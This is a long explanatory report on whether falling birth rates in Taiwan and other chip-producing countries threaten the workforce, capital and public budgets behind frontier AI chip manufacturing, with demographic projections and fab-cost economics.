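# Population decline and the economic base for AI chips

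## The argument that population decline threatens chip progress

Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and it has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. C.C. Wei, chairman and chief executive of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), connected the two facts on June 4, 2026, the day of the company's annual meeting. Taiwan's birth rate is too low, he said, and he fears that the country will eventually have too few engineers and technicians, according to CNA's *談低生育率隱憂 魏哲家：很怕以後工程師、技術員不夠* (2026). TSMC's own staff have children at five times the Taiwanese average, but Wei said that one company cannot reverse a national decline, as ETtoday's *魏哲家揭「台積電」未來隱憂 三星10年內追上是作夢* (2026) reported. (The comparison probably flatters TSMC. Hardly any of its employees are children or pensioners, and a national average per head would include both.)

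Eight days later Wei spoke at a ceremony for a new science park in Pingtung, in the rural south. He said he had worried about water as recently as May, but "what we still lack most is talent", and he called for training more workers and keeping people in the area. AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026) adds that the industry has long complained of "five shortages": water, power, labor, land and talent.

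Falling births explain only part of the engineer shortage, and perhaps a small part. An engineer who joins TSMC in 2026 was probably born around 2000, so the 2026 birth rate cannot have caused the 2026 shortage. Demand is clearly a major cause. Wei called this year's growth "insane" and said that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He listed power, chip capacity, manufacturing machines and the machine makers' own suppliers as bottlenecks, and said that TSMC had more than ten building sites under way in Taiwan (高, 2026, *台積電又被抓出來講！魏哲家揭AI晶片荒真相 4大瓶頸「到處都是」*). A company expanding that fast would struggle to find engineers even in a country with a high birth rate. The demographic worry is about the 2030s and after, when smaller generations reach working age.

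### How an AI chip gets made, and where

Nvidia and other American companies design AI chips but own no factories for making them, so they send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC, the largest foundry, held over 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking and 90 percent of the manufacturing of advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

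The foundry makes chips in a fab, a factory that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. Machines coat a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the material, and repeat the process for each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and give it a nominal size, such as 2 nanometers, which for at least a decade has not matched the smallest feature on the chip.

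AI processors need fast memory. Memory makers stack chips to make high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant mounts these stacks beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Assemblers then build the packages into servers for data centers, which must supply electricity and remove the heat, about a kilowatt per processor. The term "frontier AI hardware" refers to the most advanced processors and memory used for leading AI models.

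The geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan, in *The Death of the US Tech Sector, Part 1*, describes a similar division of labor among countries, though he calls the Dutch machines etching machines when in fact they print. In outline:

| Country | Main part in the chain |
|---|---|
| United States | Designs the leading AI processors; supplies design software, some fab machines and the lasers for lithography; home of the largest AI companies |
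| Taiwan | Makes the processors, mostly at TSMC; packages and tests them; hosts much of the server industry |
| South Korea | Largest producer of memory, including high-bandwidth memory; Samsung also runs a foundry |
| Japan | Supplies photomasks (the plates that carry the patterns), wafers, chemicals and fab machines |
| Netherlands | Makes all EUV lithography machines |
| China | Assembles electronics and makes older kinds of chips; US export controls limit its access to advanced tools |

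Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete in the most advanced chip manufacturing, and other chipmakers are falling further behind, according to *GeoTech Wars*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. *AI Supply Chains*, a talk at the Japanese research institute RIETI, describes how even the Chinese military has repeatedly tried to obtain AI chips designed in America and manufactured in Taiwan. Because buyers have so few alternative suppliers, a labor shortage in a few East Asian cities would affect every country that buys frontier AI hardware.

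### Two measures of births

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at each age. The replacement rate, about 2.1, is the level that keeps a population constant without migration. At half that level, 1.05, each generation is about half as large as the one before it.

The total fertility rate is an estimate. In an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde contrasts it with completed fertility, the number of children that women now aged 50 actually had. Completed fertility is what matters in the long run, but nobody will be able to compute it for today's young women for decades. The two can differ because a generation that postpones having children temporarily lowers the total fertility rate, even if it eventually has just as many.

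A fall in fertility affects a country slowly, starting with the youngest ages. School enrollment falls first, and employers have fewer young workers to hire about twenty years later. The total population may keep growing for years while births drop, because the large older generations are still alive.

### The four links

The strongest version of the argument is that a smaller population would buy fewer chips, so chipmakers could not recover the rising cost of fabs. There would also be fewer workers to build and staff those fabs, and fewer researchers to find improvements. An aging society would have less capital and less public money to spend on fabs and research.

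The claim about customers rests on fixed costs. As Gwern writes in *Slowing Moore's Law*, chip progress depends on large-scale production of cheap processors in ever more advanced and expensive fabs. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size and cost doubles about every two years.) In an invented example, a fab that costs $20 billion and sells 20 million chips over its life must recover $1,000 from each chip. If the next fab costs $30 billion and sells 15 million chips, it must recover $2,000 from each. At some point customers refuse the price and nobody builds the next fab. Ordinary consumers paid much of this cost for a long time. Zeihan points out in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Ready for Mass Application* that people playing video games paid for the development of the graphics processors that AI researchers later adopted. By 2026, though,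 the customers competing for TSMC's capacity were buying for AI, and their orders do not depend on how many teenagers want games consoles.

The claim about workers, Wei's fear about engineers and technicians, is the most direct of the four. Fabs need people on site, and moving fabs abroad does not remove the problem, since the Stanford Emerging Technology Review finds a significant talent shortage in the American chip industry too. The danger may be greater among suppliers than at TSMC. Zeihan counts over 9,000 companies behind TSMC's advanced chips and says that small firms with one product, one customer and no competitor account for roughly half of the steps. He thinks losing a handful of them could stop production until the network was rebuilt, which might take 10 to 15 years. His numbers are imprecise (he puts the share of high-end chips from a single Taiwanese town at 90 percent in one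 talk and 99 percent in another), and he is mostly concerned with war and the breakdown of trade. But dependence on such small firms would make retirement dangerous too. A maker of one specialized valve whose staff are all nearing 65 would have to compete for young engineers with TSMC, which can outbid almost any employer in Taiwan.

*Ultimate Resource Peaking*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, gives the most careful version of the argument about researchers. The world is producing fewer workers and potential innovators, and innovation per researcher appears to be dropping because researchers are getting older, need longer to reach the edge of what is known, and need more collaborators to push past it. If chip technology follows the same pattern, it needs a growing supply of researchers just to keep its pace, which is harder to achieve with a shrinking generation of students.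 *Demographic Decline as an X-Risk Amplifier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to East Asia, where very low fertility coincides with several of the world's main technology centers. The post presents many of its statistics too loosely to trust, but this part of its reasoning does not depend on them.

The remaining argument concerns money. In *The Death of the US Tech Sector, Part 2*, Zeihan argues that Americans born in the postwar baby boom invested heavily in stocks and bonds as they approached retirement, which gave technology companies cheap capital from about 2005. Over two thirds of them have now retired and moved their savings into safer assets such as government debt, and the smaller generation behind them cannot replace those savings. He says that capital costs four to five times what it did five years earlier. That multiple is weak evidence about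 aging, because interest rates started near zero and central banks raised them to fight inflation. His conclusion is also hard to square with TSMC's spending, since the company is putting $165 billion into factories in Arizona while it builds in Taiwan.

The argument about shrinking public budgets is easier to defend because it needs only arithmetic. Suppose a government has committed half of its revenue to pensions and debt. If revenue falls by 30 percent and the commitments stay fixed, the money left for everything else falls from 50 to 20 percent of the original revenue, a cut of 60 percent. Chipmaking relies on that remaining money. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, research and training, and Wei was counting on the Taiwanese government to connect the island's reservoirs so his fabs would not run short of water.

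These claims depend on different groups of people. Chips sell worldwide, so revenue depends on world population and, much more, on what buyers can afford. Capital moves easily between countries and researchers move less easily, while technicians and taxpayers mostly stay where they are. A low birth rate in Taiwan therefore threatens the staffing of Taiwanese fabs far more than the market for their chips. Showing that there will be enough customers does not resolve the concern about staffing.

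### The reply that the decline is slow

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that most countries will shrink gently, if at all. The projections he used have Germany's population falling from 80 million to 70 million by 2100. His steep cases were Japan, which falls from 125 million to 70 million, and China, which falls from 1.4 billion to 800 million, but even these declines average only about 0.7 percent a year. An industry that raises output per worker faster than that can lose workers at the same rate and still produce more. Alexander also thought that the growing difficulty of research would affect innovation far more than a 30 percent fall in population.

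This reply works only if total population is the right measure. It roughly is for world chip sales, but it is a poor guide to staffing fabs, because a country's total includes tens of millions of retired people, while employers recruit from people in their early twenties. At a fertility rate of 1.05, the number of young people halves in about thirty years, a fall of about 2.3 percent a year, or three times the rate in Alexander's steep cases. Chipmakers employ a modest share of any country's workforce, so they could still grow for a long time by hiring people away from other industries. How long depends on what they pay and how many workers the other industries can give up.

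The reply also depends on the projections being right. Alexander expected world population to keep rising until about 2100. Asia Times reports that Fernández-Villaverde expects it to peak in about thirty years, earlier than official forecasts, partly because those forecasts assume that fertility will rebound from its present lows. Writers who argue for more people add in Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, that population could then fall as fast and exponentially as it rose.

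### The reply that AI will arrive first

Alexander's main reason for not worrying was that he expected AI, or failing that genetic engineering, to transform the world before 2100. He put the chance that neither would do so at perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Writers on internet forums have extended this idea, arguing that falling populations might break up the trade and industry that produce AI chips before AI can do human work. If AI can do that work first, the missing workers matter much less.

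The economist Robin Hanson tried to put a deadline on this race in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumed that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy, and that the economy grows for about thirty more years and then shrinks indefinitely. A shrinking economy produces a finite total over all future time, so he asked how many extra years of ordinary growth would yield the same total. If the growing economy doubles every D years and the shrinking one halves every H years, the answer is

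T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

If D is 23.9 years and the halving time H is 60 years, which corresponds to a world fertility rate of about 1.48, then T is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92. Hanson accepted that cheap enough human-level AI would let growth continue, but thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build in time. AI progress since then has made that judgment look too pessimistic. The formula also treats all innovation alike, but chip research could keep growing in a shrinking economy if it took a larger share of the people and money.

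AI could make up for a shrinking workforce in chipmaking only if it arrived before the labor shortage, cost less than the people it replaced, and could do the particular jobs that fabs cannot fill. Arriving before 2100 would not be enough. Zeihan argues in *Can AI Replace Those Retiring Boomers* that AI falls short on the last condition, because it helps most with office work and the gaps are in manual trades. He expects capable mobile robots in the 2040s. The difference between office and manual work also answers Alexander's remark that it is odd to fear labor shortages and mass unemployment at once, since both could happen if AI replaced chip designers and left fabs short of technicians.

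AI that could replace chip engineers would itself run on chips, so the present workforce has to keep the fabs going until that AI is ready. A child born in Taiwan in 2026 would not start work as an engineer until the late 2040s, so if AI could do the job by 2035, low births now would not leave TSMC short of engineers. The people it will recruit in the early 2030s are already in school.

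## From births to workers in the chip-producing countries

Nearly everyone who will start work in Taiwan before the mid-2040s has already been born, and the same is true in other countries. Statisticians can therefore forecast the number of new workers by counting living children and subtracting the few who will die young. Only migration could change the result much. Forecasts for the 2050s and later are far less reliable because they depend on how many children people will choose to have, which demographers have predicted poorly.

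The delay between birth and work also limits what family policy can do for chipmakers. Even if Taiwan doubled its births in 2027, TSMC would get no extra graduates until about 2049, and meanwhile would probably lose some working hours to parental leave.

### When each Taiwanese cohort reaches 22

Taiwan had 213,598 births in 2015 and 181,601 in 2018, according to Michael Turton's Taipei Times column *Notes from Central Taiwan* (2026). In 2025 births fell for the tenth year in a row, to 107,812. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population projected to nearly halve by 2075* (2026) reports that the National Development Council, the government's planning agency, expects between 92,000 and 97,000 births in 2026, with a central estimate of 94,000. Each cohort, meaning everyone born in the same year, can start college at 18 and start work as graduates at 22.

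| Born in | Births | Turn 18 | Turn 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 166,000 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 2015 | 213,598 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 2018 | 181,601 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 2025 | 107,812 | 2043 | 2047 |
| 2026 | about 94,000 (forecast) | 2044 | 2048 |

The decline is uneven. Taiwan has 200,406 18-year-olds in 2026 and will have 195,309 in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population of young people shrinking, 85+ to rise above 500K* (2026). These two groups will turn 22 in about 2030 and 2031, and the small group born in 2010 will turn 22 in 2032. The number of 22-year-olds will then recover for a while, because Taiwan had more than 200,000 births in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2016. Unless many people born in those years leave, Taiwan will have more 22-year-olds in 2037 than in 2032.

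Births in Taiwan halved between 2015 and 2025, so the number of 22-year-olds will halve between 2037 and 2047, an average drop of 6.6 percent a year. The council projects that the total population will take about half a century to shrink by a similar share, falling 48 percent by 2075. Wei's fear of having too few engineers is therefore well founded, but falling births will not cause the worst of the shortage until the 2040s, and they would be a poor explanation for any trouble TSMC has finding graduates in 2035.

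Turton applies the same arithmetic to a government target. President Lai Ching-te's administration wants to train at least 500,000 AI professionals by 2040. Taiwan had just under 1.8 million births from 2010 to 2018, and the target equals 28 percent of those people, who will be 21 to 30 years old in 2040. Turton thinks the target is hopeless. But the government could also count foreigners and retrained older workers, and it has not said how many of the 500,000 it expects from each group.

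### Retirement and the working-age population

The number of workers depends on how many people leave the workforce as well as how many graduates enter it. Each year the working-age population, here people aged 15 to 64, gains those who turn 15 and loses those who turn 65. Taiwan's older cohorts are much larger than its young ones. One baby boom added 3.78 million people between 1958 and 1966 and another added 2.89 million between 1976 and 1982, according to Interior Ministry data in the Taipei Times (2025).

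The first of these generations began turning 65 in 2023 and will finish in 2031. About 420,000 people reach 65 each year, before subtracting those who died or emigrated earlier, while about 200,000 turn 15. The difference is close to the annual loss of 200,000 that the council projected (Taipei Times, 2025).

About 410,000 people from the second generation will turn 65 each year between 2041 and 2047. Children born from 2026 to 2032 will turn 15 in those same years. If fewer than 100,000 of them are born in Taiwan each year, the working-age population will then shrink by about 300,000 people a year, about one and a half times today's loss.

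The council's newest projection, from August 2026, fits this arithmetic. It starts with about 15.8 million people of working age in 2026. ETtoday's *台灣人口50年後剩1215萬！國發會示警* (2026) puts the working-age share in 2045 at 57.9 percent of a total population of 19.98 million, or 11.6 million people. The working-age population is projected to fall below 10 million by 2051 and to about 5.1 million in 2075. Linear interpolation between the published years gives about 12.9 million for 2040 and 8 million for 2060.

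Comparison with the council's previous projection shows that the earlier part of such a forecast is firm. In 2024 the council expected 13.17 million people of working age in 2040, only about 2 percent more than the new figures imply, even though it has since cut its long-run fertility assumption by a fifth. A shortfall in births in 2025 does not reduce the working-age population until 2040, when the missing children would have turned 15.

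The Taipei Times (2026) quotes an official who expects the inflow of young workers over the next 15 years to be about 20 percent lower than the council had forecast. This is hard to reconcile with the timing of births, because everyone who will turn 18 by 2041 was born by 2023, before the council made that forecast. Young people might stay in education longer or emigrate more, but a fall in births cannot explain a cut of that size so soon.

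The remaining workers will also be older. People aged 45 to 64 made up 44.8 percent of the working-age population in 2024 and will make up more than half from 2037. By 2045 half of all Taiwanese will be over 57. The council expects 2.2 people of working age for each person over 64 in 2035 and only 0.8 in 2075, which is the demographic basis for the worry about pensions squeezing other public spending. (These ratios treat everyone over 64 as a dependent. If many people work until 70, the burden is lighter.)

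### The forecast of 480,000 missing workers by 2030

The National Development Council has also forecast that Taiwan will be short of 480,000 workers by 2030. This shortage is the forecast demand for workers minus the forecast supply, and it equals about 3 percent of today's working-age population. Turton cites the number, as does Baravelli (2026) in *Taiwan's Labor Shortages in Key Sectors and the Skill Mismatch*, a paper from a Swedish research institute.

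The council has since revised its population figures downward, but the revision mostly concerned future births. Almost all the people who could work in 2030 were born before 2013, and the council already knew how many there were. The revision therefore doesn't support Turton's view that 480,000 is probably too low.

Demand is the uncertain part. Neither Turton nor Baravelli gives the council's assumptions about economic growth, wages or automation, and a gap of this size is sensitive to all of them. With invented totals of 12 million workers needed in 2030 and 11.52 million available, the gap disappears if employers need 4 percent fewer workers than forecast and doubles if they need 4 percent more. Employers also respond to a shortage by raising pay, dropping some work or buying machines, so the number of jobs left empty seldom matches the forecast gap.

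A Labor Ministry survey in September 2025 found 276,000 vacancies, a third of them in manufacturing, according to Baravelli. The difference between this figure and 480,000 is not a measured trend, because the survey counted vacancies at one moment and the larger number is a forecast gap. Baravelli also reports youth unemployment of about 12 percent. Taiwan evidently has both unemployed young people and employers short of staff, a mismatch that more births would not fix.

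The labor economist Hsin Ping-lung made a related complaint when the August projection came out. He said the council had shown how the supply of workers would fall, but policy also needs a forecast of demand, especially since AI will change demand at different speeds in different industries. If demand falls faster than supply, the result is unemployment, and if it falls more slowly, the shortage continues.

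### Why the forecasts for later decades keep changing

Taiwan's official forecasters have repeatedly overestimated births. In 2022 they projected a total fertility rate of 1.12 in 2035, which would be the lowest in the world (Taipei Times, 2022). By 2025 the rate had already fallen to 0.695.

The 2024 projection offered three scenarios but did little better. Its worst case had 126,000 births in 2025, and the real number was about 18,000 lower, according to the Taipei Times (2026), so the projection's range was too narrow. It also projected that annual births would fall below 100,000 in 2040, but they will almost certainly do so in 2026. Cheng Chih-yu, a labor scholar at National Chengchi University in Taipei, blames habitual optimism about fertility and thinks readers should discount the council's results accordingly.

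In August 2026 the council lowered all three scenarios:

| Scenario | 2024 projection: fertility rate in 2070 | 2026 projection: fertility rate in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The council also began using the numbers of prenatal checkups and marriages to project births over the next few years, which should help because both come before births. In its medium scenario, fertility still recovers from 0.695 to 0.8.

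Taiwan's births fell 16 percent in the first half of 2026, to 46,344 from 55,375 in the same months of 2025, according to CNA's *台灣總人口連30月負成長 上半年新生兒數4.6萬* (2026). By the end of July, Taiwan had recorded about 54,300 births and more than twice as many deaths, according to 香港中通社's *台當局估人口2045年跌破2000萬 50年後或減半* (2026). If the year ends with 94,000 births, 13 percent fewer than in 2025, the fertility rate will be only a little above 0.6, because the number of women of childbearing age falls much more slowly than births. That would be close to the rate that the council's low scenario projects for 2075. One year's figures may not reflect a lasting decline, though, because couples who postpone a child may still have one later.

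Births in Taiwan are falling because there are fewer potential mothers and fewer marriages. The number of women aged 20 to 49 has fallen since 2005, and earlier births have already determined most of its future path. Low fertility is hard to undo once it has lasted a generation, because there are then fewer potential mothers. The girls born in 2025 will be 30 in 2055. To match the number of births in 2025, they would need to have about two children each, roughly three times the current rate.

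### The six countries compared

Taiwan is the extreme case among the countries that frontier AI hardware depends on. The table uses ages 15 to 64 throughout.

| Country | Total fertility rate, about 2025 | Working-age population now | Working-age population around 2050 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.695 | 15.8 million | just under 10 million | −37% |
| South Korea | 0.8 | about 36 million | about 24 million | −33% |
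| Japan | 1.14 | about 73.5 million | 54.9 million | −25% |
| China | about 1.0 | about 970 million | about 745 million | −23% |
| Netherlands | about 1.4 | about 11.6 million | about 11 million | about −5% |
| United States | 1.57 | about 220 million | 220 to 230 million | little change |

The later figures for Taiwan and Japan are for 2051, and Japan's comes from the Statistics Bureau of Japan's official yearbook, *第75回 日本統計年鑑*. The figures for South Korea and China are the working-age shares in *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a databook from the Japanese labor research institute JILPT, multiplied by United Nations population forecasts of about 45 million for South Korea and 1.26 billion for China. The American and Dutch figures are rough estimates because they depend mostly on immigration.

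The two countries that make most of the advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory will lose workers fastest, while those that design the processors and build the EUV machines will lose few or none. This is a problem for the supply chain because Dutch optical engineers cannot replace fab workers in Hsinchu. The rate of decline also varies widely within East Asia. Japan's working-age population will be falling by about 0.8 percent a year in the early 2050s, and Taiwan's will be falling about three times as fast in the late 2040s.

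China's decline of over 200 million is by far the largest in absolute terms, but it would still have about thirty times as many working-age people as South Korea, and a tiny share of them could staff a large chip industry. Its longer-term outlook may be worse than the table suggests. Thompson thinks Chinese fertility may already be below Japan's, and he cites a study in which the share of young Chinese women who wanted no children rose from about 5 percent in 2012 to 47 percent in 2023. Survey answers don't reliably predict what people will do, and such a large change in eleven years raises some doubt about the measurement, but even a much smaller real change would lower births.

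In some other Asian countries, the working-age share of the population is rising or holding steady. JILPT's figures show it increasing from 66 percent to 69 percent in the Philippines by 2050 and staying near 68 percent in India. Asia as a whole will have no shortage of young adults, so migration policy will matter a great deal to the countries that lack them.

### South Korea's small recovery

Until recently South Korea was the standard example of extremely low fertility. According to Thompson, UN demographers expected 350,000 births there in 2023, but the country had 230,000. Fertility fell to about 0.72 children per woman that year. It has since risen to 0.8, and Taiwan is now the lowest in a comparison given in August 2026 by Hsieh Chia-yi, head of human resources development at Taiwan's National Development Council. She put Japan at 1.14 and Singapore at 0.87.

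Hsieh attributes South Korea's rise in births to more marriages and more women of childbearing age. More women in their early thirties means more births even if the fertility rate stays the same. This effect is temporary, because the women born in the early 1990s, when South Korea had comparatively many births, are now at the most common ages for having children, and much smaller cohorts come after them. More marriages can raise the fertility rate itself, because few South Korean children are born outside marriage. However, couples had put off some of these weddings during the pandemic, so part of the increase in marriages may also be temporary.

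The rise is real and shows that fertility does not always keep falling. But at 0.8 children per woman, each generation is still less than 40 percent as large as the one before. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, will not benefit before the mid-2040s, because the extra babies born in 2024 and 2025 will turn 22 in 2046 and 2047. In Taiwan, as Hsieh pointed out, marriages and the number of potential mothers are both still falling.

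### When world population will peak

Disagreement about future births is largest for the world as a whole. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde expects the peak in about 2055. In October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its current one, so its medium scenario does not reflect the latest falls in births in Taiwan and elsewhere.

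Both sides agree that population will keep growing for decades while the large older generations are still alive, an effect demographers call momentum. Fernández-Villaverde thinks that world fertility dropped below replacement in about 2023 and that the number of children has been falling since about 2012. He expects the total population to start falling when the generation born in the 1950s and 1960s dies.

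The two forecasts differ in their assumptions about fertility over the next few decades. The UN publishes low, medium and high scenarios, and Fernández-Villaverde's forecast is almost exactly the same as the low one. He told Thompson that they were "already fighting about the second decimal", but small differences compound. If women have 2.0 children on average, each generation is about 95 percent as large as the one before, and after three generations 86 percent remains, compared with 63 percent if they have 1.8.

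He attributes the UN's higher figures to its history. Governments set up its population work when they feared a population explosion, he says, and after warning about growth for sixty years, the UN finds it hard to reverse itself. This may be true, but he admits his own record is poor. In 2001 he would have guessed that Colombia's fertility would be 1.7 or 1.8 children per woman by 2026, and it is about 1.1. He had no institution's reputation to protect, so the simpler explanation is that nearly everyone assumed fertility would settle near two children per woman, and it kept falling.

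The UN's past errors are better evidence for Fernández-Villaverde's view than its motives are. Its 2024 forecast for world population in 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade earlier, and its forecasts for East Asia have missed by wide margins, mostly by being too high. A peak well before the 2080s therefore looks likely. Whether it comes as early as 2055 depends heavily on sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility is still high and, as he concedes, the data are poor.

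An earlier peak would reduce the number of potential chip buyers and migrant engineers in the second half of the century, but it would hardly affect the workforce chipmakers can recruit at home before the mid-2040s.

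## The rising cost of a chip factory and how it is financed

A shortage of customers or capital would hurt chipmakers mainly because chip factories cost so much, and the industry has worried about that cost for half a century. Robert Noyce, then chairman of Intel, wrote in 1977 that economics would probably limit miniaturization before physics did, as Schaller (1996) recounts in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*.

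### Rock's law and the price of a fab

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years, or 19 percent a year. Gordon Moore credited the rule to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025). The rule worked well for decades. According to Quartz (2026), a fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and about $14 billion in 2015, so the cost doubled about every 3.7 years.

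Since then costs have risen much more slowly. In December 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a 2-nanometer fab would cost $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3-nanometer fab of the same size (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*; SemiMedia, *IBS*, 2023). In November 2026 TSMC applied for tax relief on a cheaper fab in Texas, which would cost $22.6 billion and make chips at 2 nanometers or better from 2031, according to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*.

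| Date | Fab | Cost | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Typical new fab | about $4 million | |
| 2015 | Leading-edge fab | about $14 billion | |
| 2018 plan, production from 2020 | TSMC, 5 nanometers, first three phases in Tainan | about $17 billion | over 80,000 |
| 2023 estimate | 3 nanometers | about $20 billion | about 50,000 |
| 2023 estimate | 2 nanometers | about $28 billion | about 50,000 |
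| 2026 plan, production from 2031 | TSMC, 2 nanometers or better, Texas | $22.6 billion | |

If the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years from $14 billion in 2015, it would reach $79 billion in 2025, when TSMC began making 2-nanometer chips in volume, and $224 billion in 2031. The IBS estimate is about a third of the 2025 figure, and the Texas plan is a tenth of the 2031 figure.

TSMC had committed $165 billion to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona, which averages less than $28 billion per fab. Quartz nevertheless cites the total as evidence that costs are still following Rock's law. TSMC raised the commitment to $265 billion in July 2026. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the extra money will pay for at least four more 2-nanometer fabs and for advanced packaging, which leaves an average of at most $25 billion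 per fab.

Rock's law could not have lasted in any case. TSMC's $17 billion site cost about 0.02 percent of world output in 2020. If fab costs kept doubling every four years and world output doubled every 25, a single fab would cost a year of world output by about 2080.

Fabs differ in size, so cost per unit of capacity is a better measure than total cost. TSMC, for example, planned its 5-nanometer site for 60 percent more wafers than the fabs that IBS priced. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, compared TSMC's spending plans for two generations at the same site in Arizona. They found that capacity for 3-nanometer chips cost 38 to 55 percent more per monthly wafer than capacity for 5-nanometer chips. The range is wide because they had only rumors about how far the older fab had overrun its budget. The IBS estimates imply a further 40 percent increase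 for the step to 2 nanometers. Together the two steps amount to an increase of 13 to 15 percent a year between 2020 and late 2025, a rate that doubles the cost per unit of capacity every five to six years.

### What the money buys

Machines account for most of a fab's cost. Quartz puts their share at 70 to 80 percent, and Patel and Ahmad put it at about 80 percent. The share is lower for projects in the United States. TSMC's Texas budget has about $14 billion for machines and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*), so machines make up 62 percent. At Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, they make up 65 percent. The engineering firm HDR also puts machines at about 65 percent, with the building and its utilities at about 30 percent and connecting the machines at most of the rest.

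High American building costs can explain the difference. Semiconductor Digest reports an estimate by Blaschitz, a fab builder, that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while tools cost about the same. If tools make up 75 percent of the cost of a Taiwanese fab, doubling the price of everything else lowers their share to 60 percent and raises the total by a quarter. American fabs also take longer to finish, 38 months against about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan, so the money invested goes longer without earning a return. TSMC can limit that loss by ordering tools late, and it has budgeted most of its Texas tool spending for 2030, the year before production starts.

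The most expensive tools are ASML's EUV machines. According to Quartz, the newest type costs about $380 million and the previous one about $183 million, and lithography can take up about 20 percent of a fab's total budget. In a $30 billion fab, that is $6 billion, enough for about 16 of the newer machines or 33 of the older ones, though some of it goes to simpler lithography tools. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024. Machines that etch the wafers or deposit material on them cost less each, but a fab needs so many that they take up 40 to 50 percent of the equipment budget.

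Each new node costs more mainly because it needs more steps. The number of patterned layers has typically risen by 5 to 15 percent from one major node to the next, according to the consultancy BCG. Each extra layer adds another round of coating, printing and etching, so the fab needs more machines to make the same number of wafers, and a larger cleanroom to hold them. TSMC's original 3-nanometer process used EUV light for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as its 5-nanometer process did. The original version proved so expensive and hard to manufacture that TSMC developed a second one with 19 EUV layers.

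The building is expensive for similar reasons. Blaschitz describes a fab with 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. In the cleanest rooms, a cubic meter of air may contain no more than 10 particles. Air handling, exhaust and water purification make up nearly two thirds of the building's cost, compared with less than a fifth in an ordinary house.

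A chipmaker must also pay for the research that produces each new process. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on plants and equipment, and often over 40 to 60 percent once research is included, according to a Conversable Economist post that draws on work by the economist Brian Albrecht and three colleagues. Research therefore takes up to about a tenth of revenue. TSMC's customers pay separately to design their chips. A design can cost over $100 million and take two years, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. At $100 million, the design adds $100 to the cost of each chip if the customer sells a million of them, and $10,000 if it sells ten thousand, so only products with high sales or very high prices can use the newest process.

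### The revenue a fab needs

A fab is worth building only if it brings in enough revenue to cover four yearly costs:

minimum revenue = I/L + r × I + running costs + research

Here I is the money invested and L is the fab's useful life in years. Depreciation, I/L, is the part of the purchase price that each year's sales must recover. The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders demand. A company that pays for a fab from its own profits must still count this cost, because it could have invested the money elsewhere.

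This example uses a $30 billion fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month. The useful life, running costs and research bill are round, invented numbers.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $30 billion over 10 years | $3 billion |
| Cost of capital | 10 percent of $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Running costs | half fixed, half in proportion to output | $4 billion |
| Research | the fab's share of a company program | $2 billion |
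| Minimum revenue | | $12 billion |

The fab makes 600,000 wafers a year, so it must earn $20,000 from each in the first year, and less later as the owner recovers the investment and the cost of capital declines. This minimum price depends most on the fab's useful life. If the fab became obsolete after five years, depreciation would double and the minimum price would rise to $25,000.

IBS put the price of a 2-nanometer wafer at $30,000. At that price, the fab would bring in $18 billion of revenue a year. A leading-edge fab running at full capacity is therefore very profitable, which fits TSMC's willingness to build so many.

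An official forecast for TSMC's next node looks far too low by comparison. According to *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* (권, 2026), the company is building four fabs in Taichung, in central Taiwan, for 1.4-nanometer chips, and the science park's administration expects them to bring in over NT$500 billion a year together. That is roughly $4 billion per fab, or only about 11,000 wafers a month at $30,000 a wafer, too few to justify a modern fab. The administration's figure is probably a cautious minimum.

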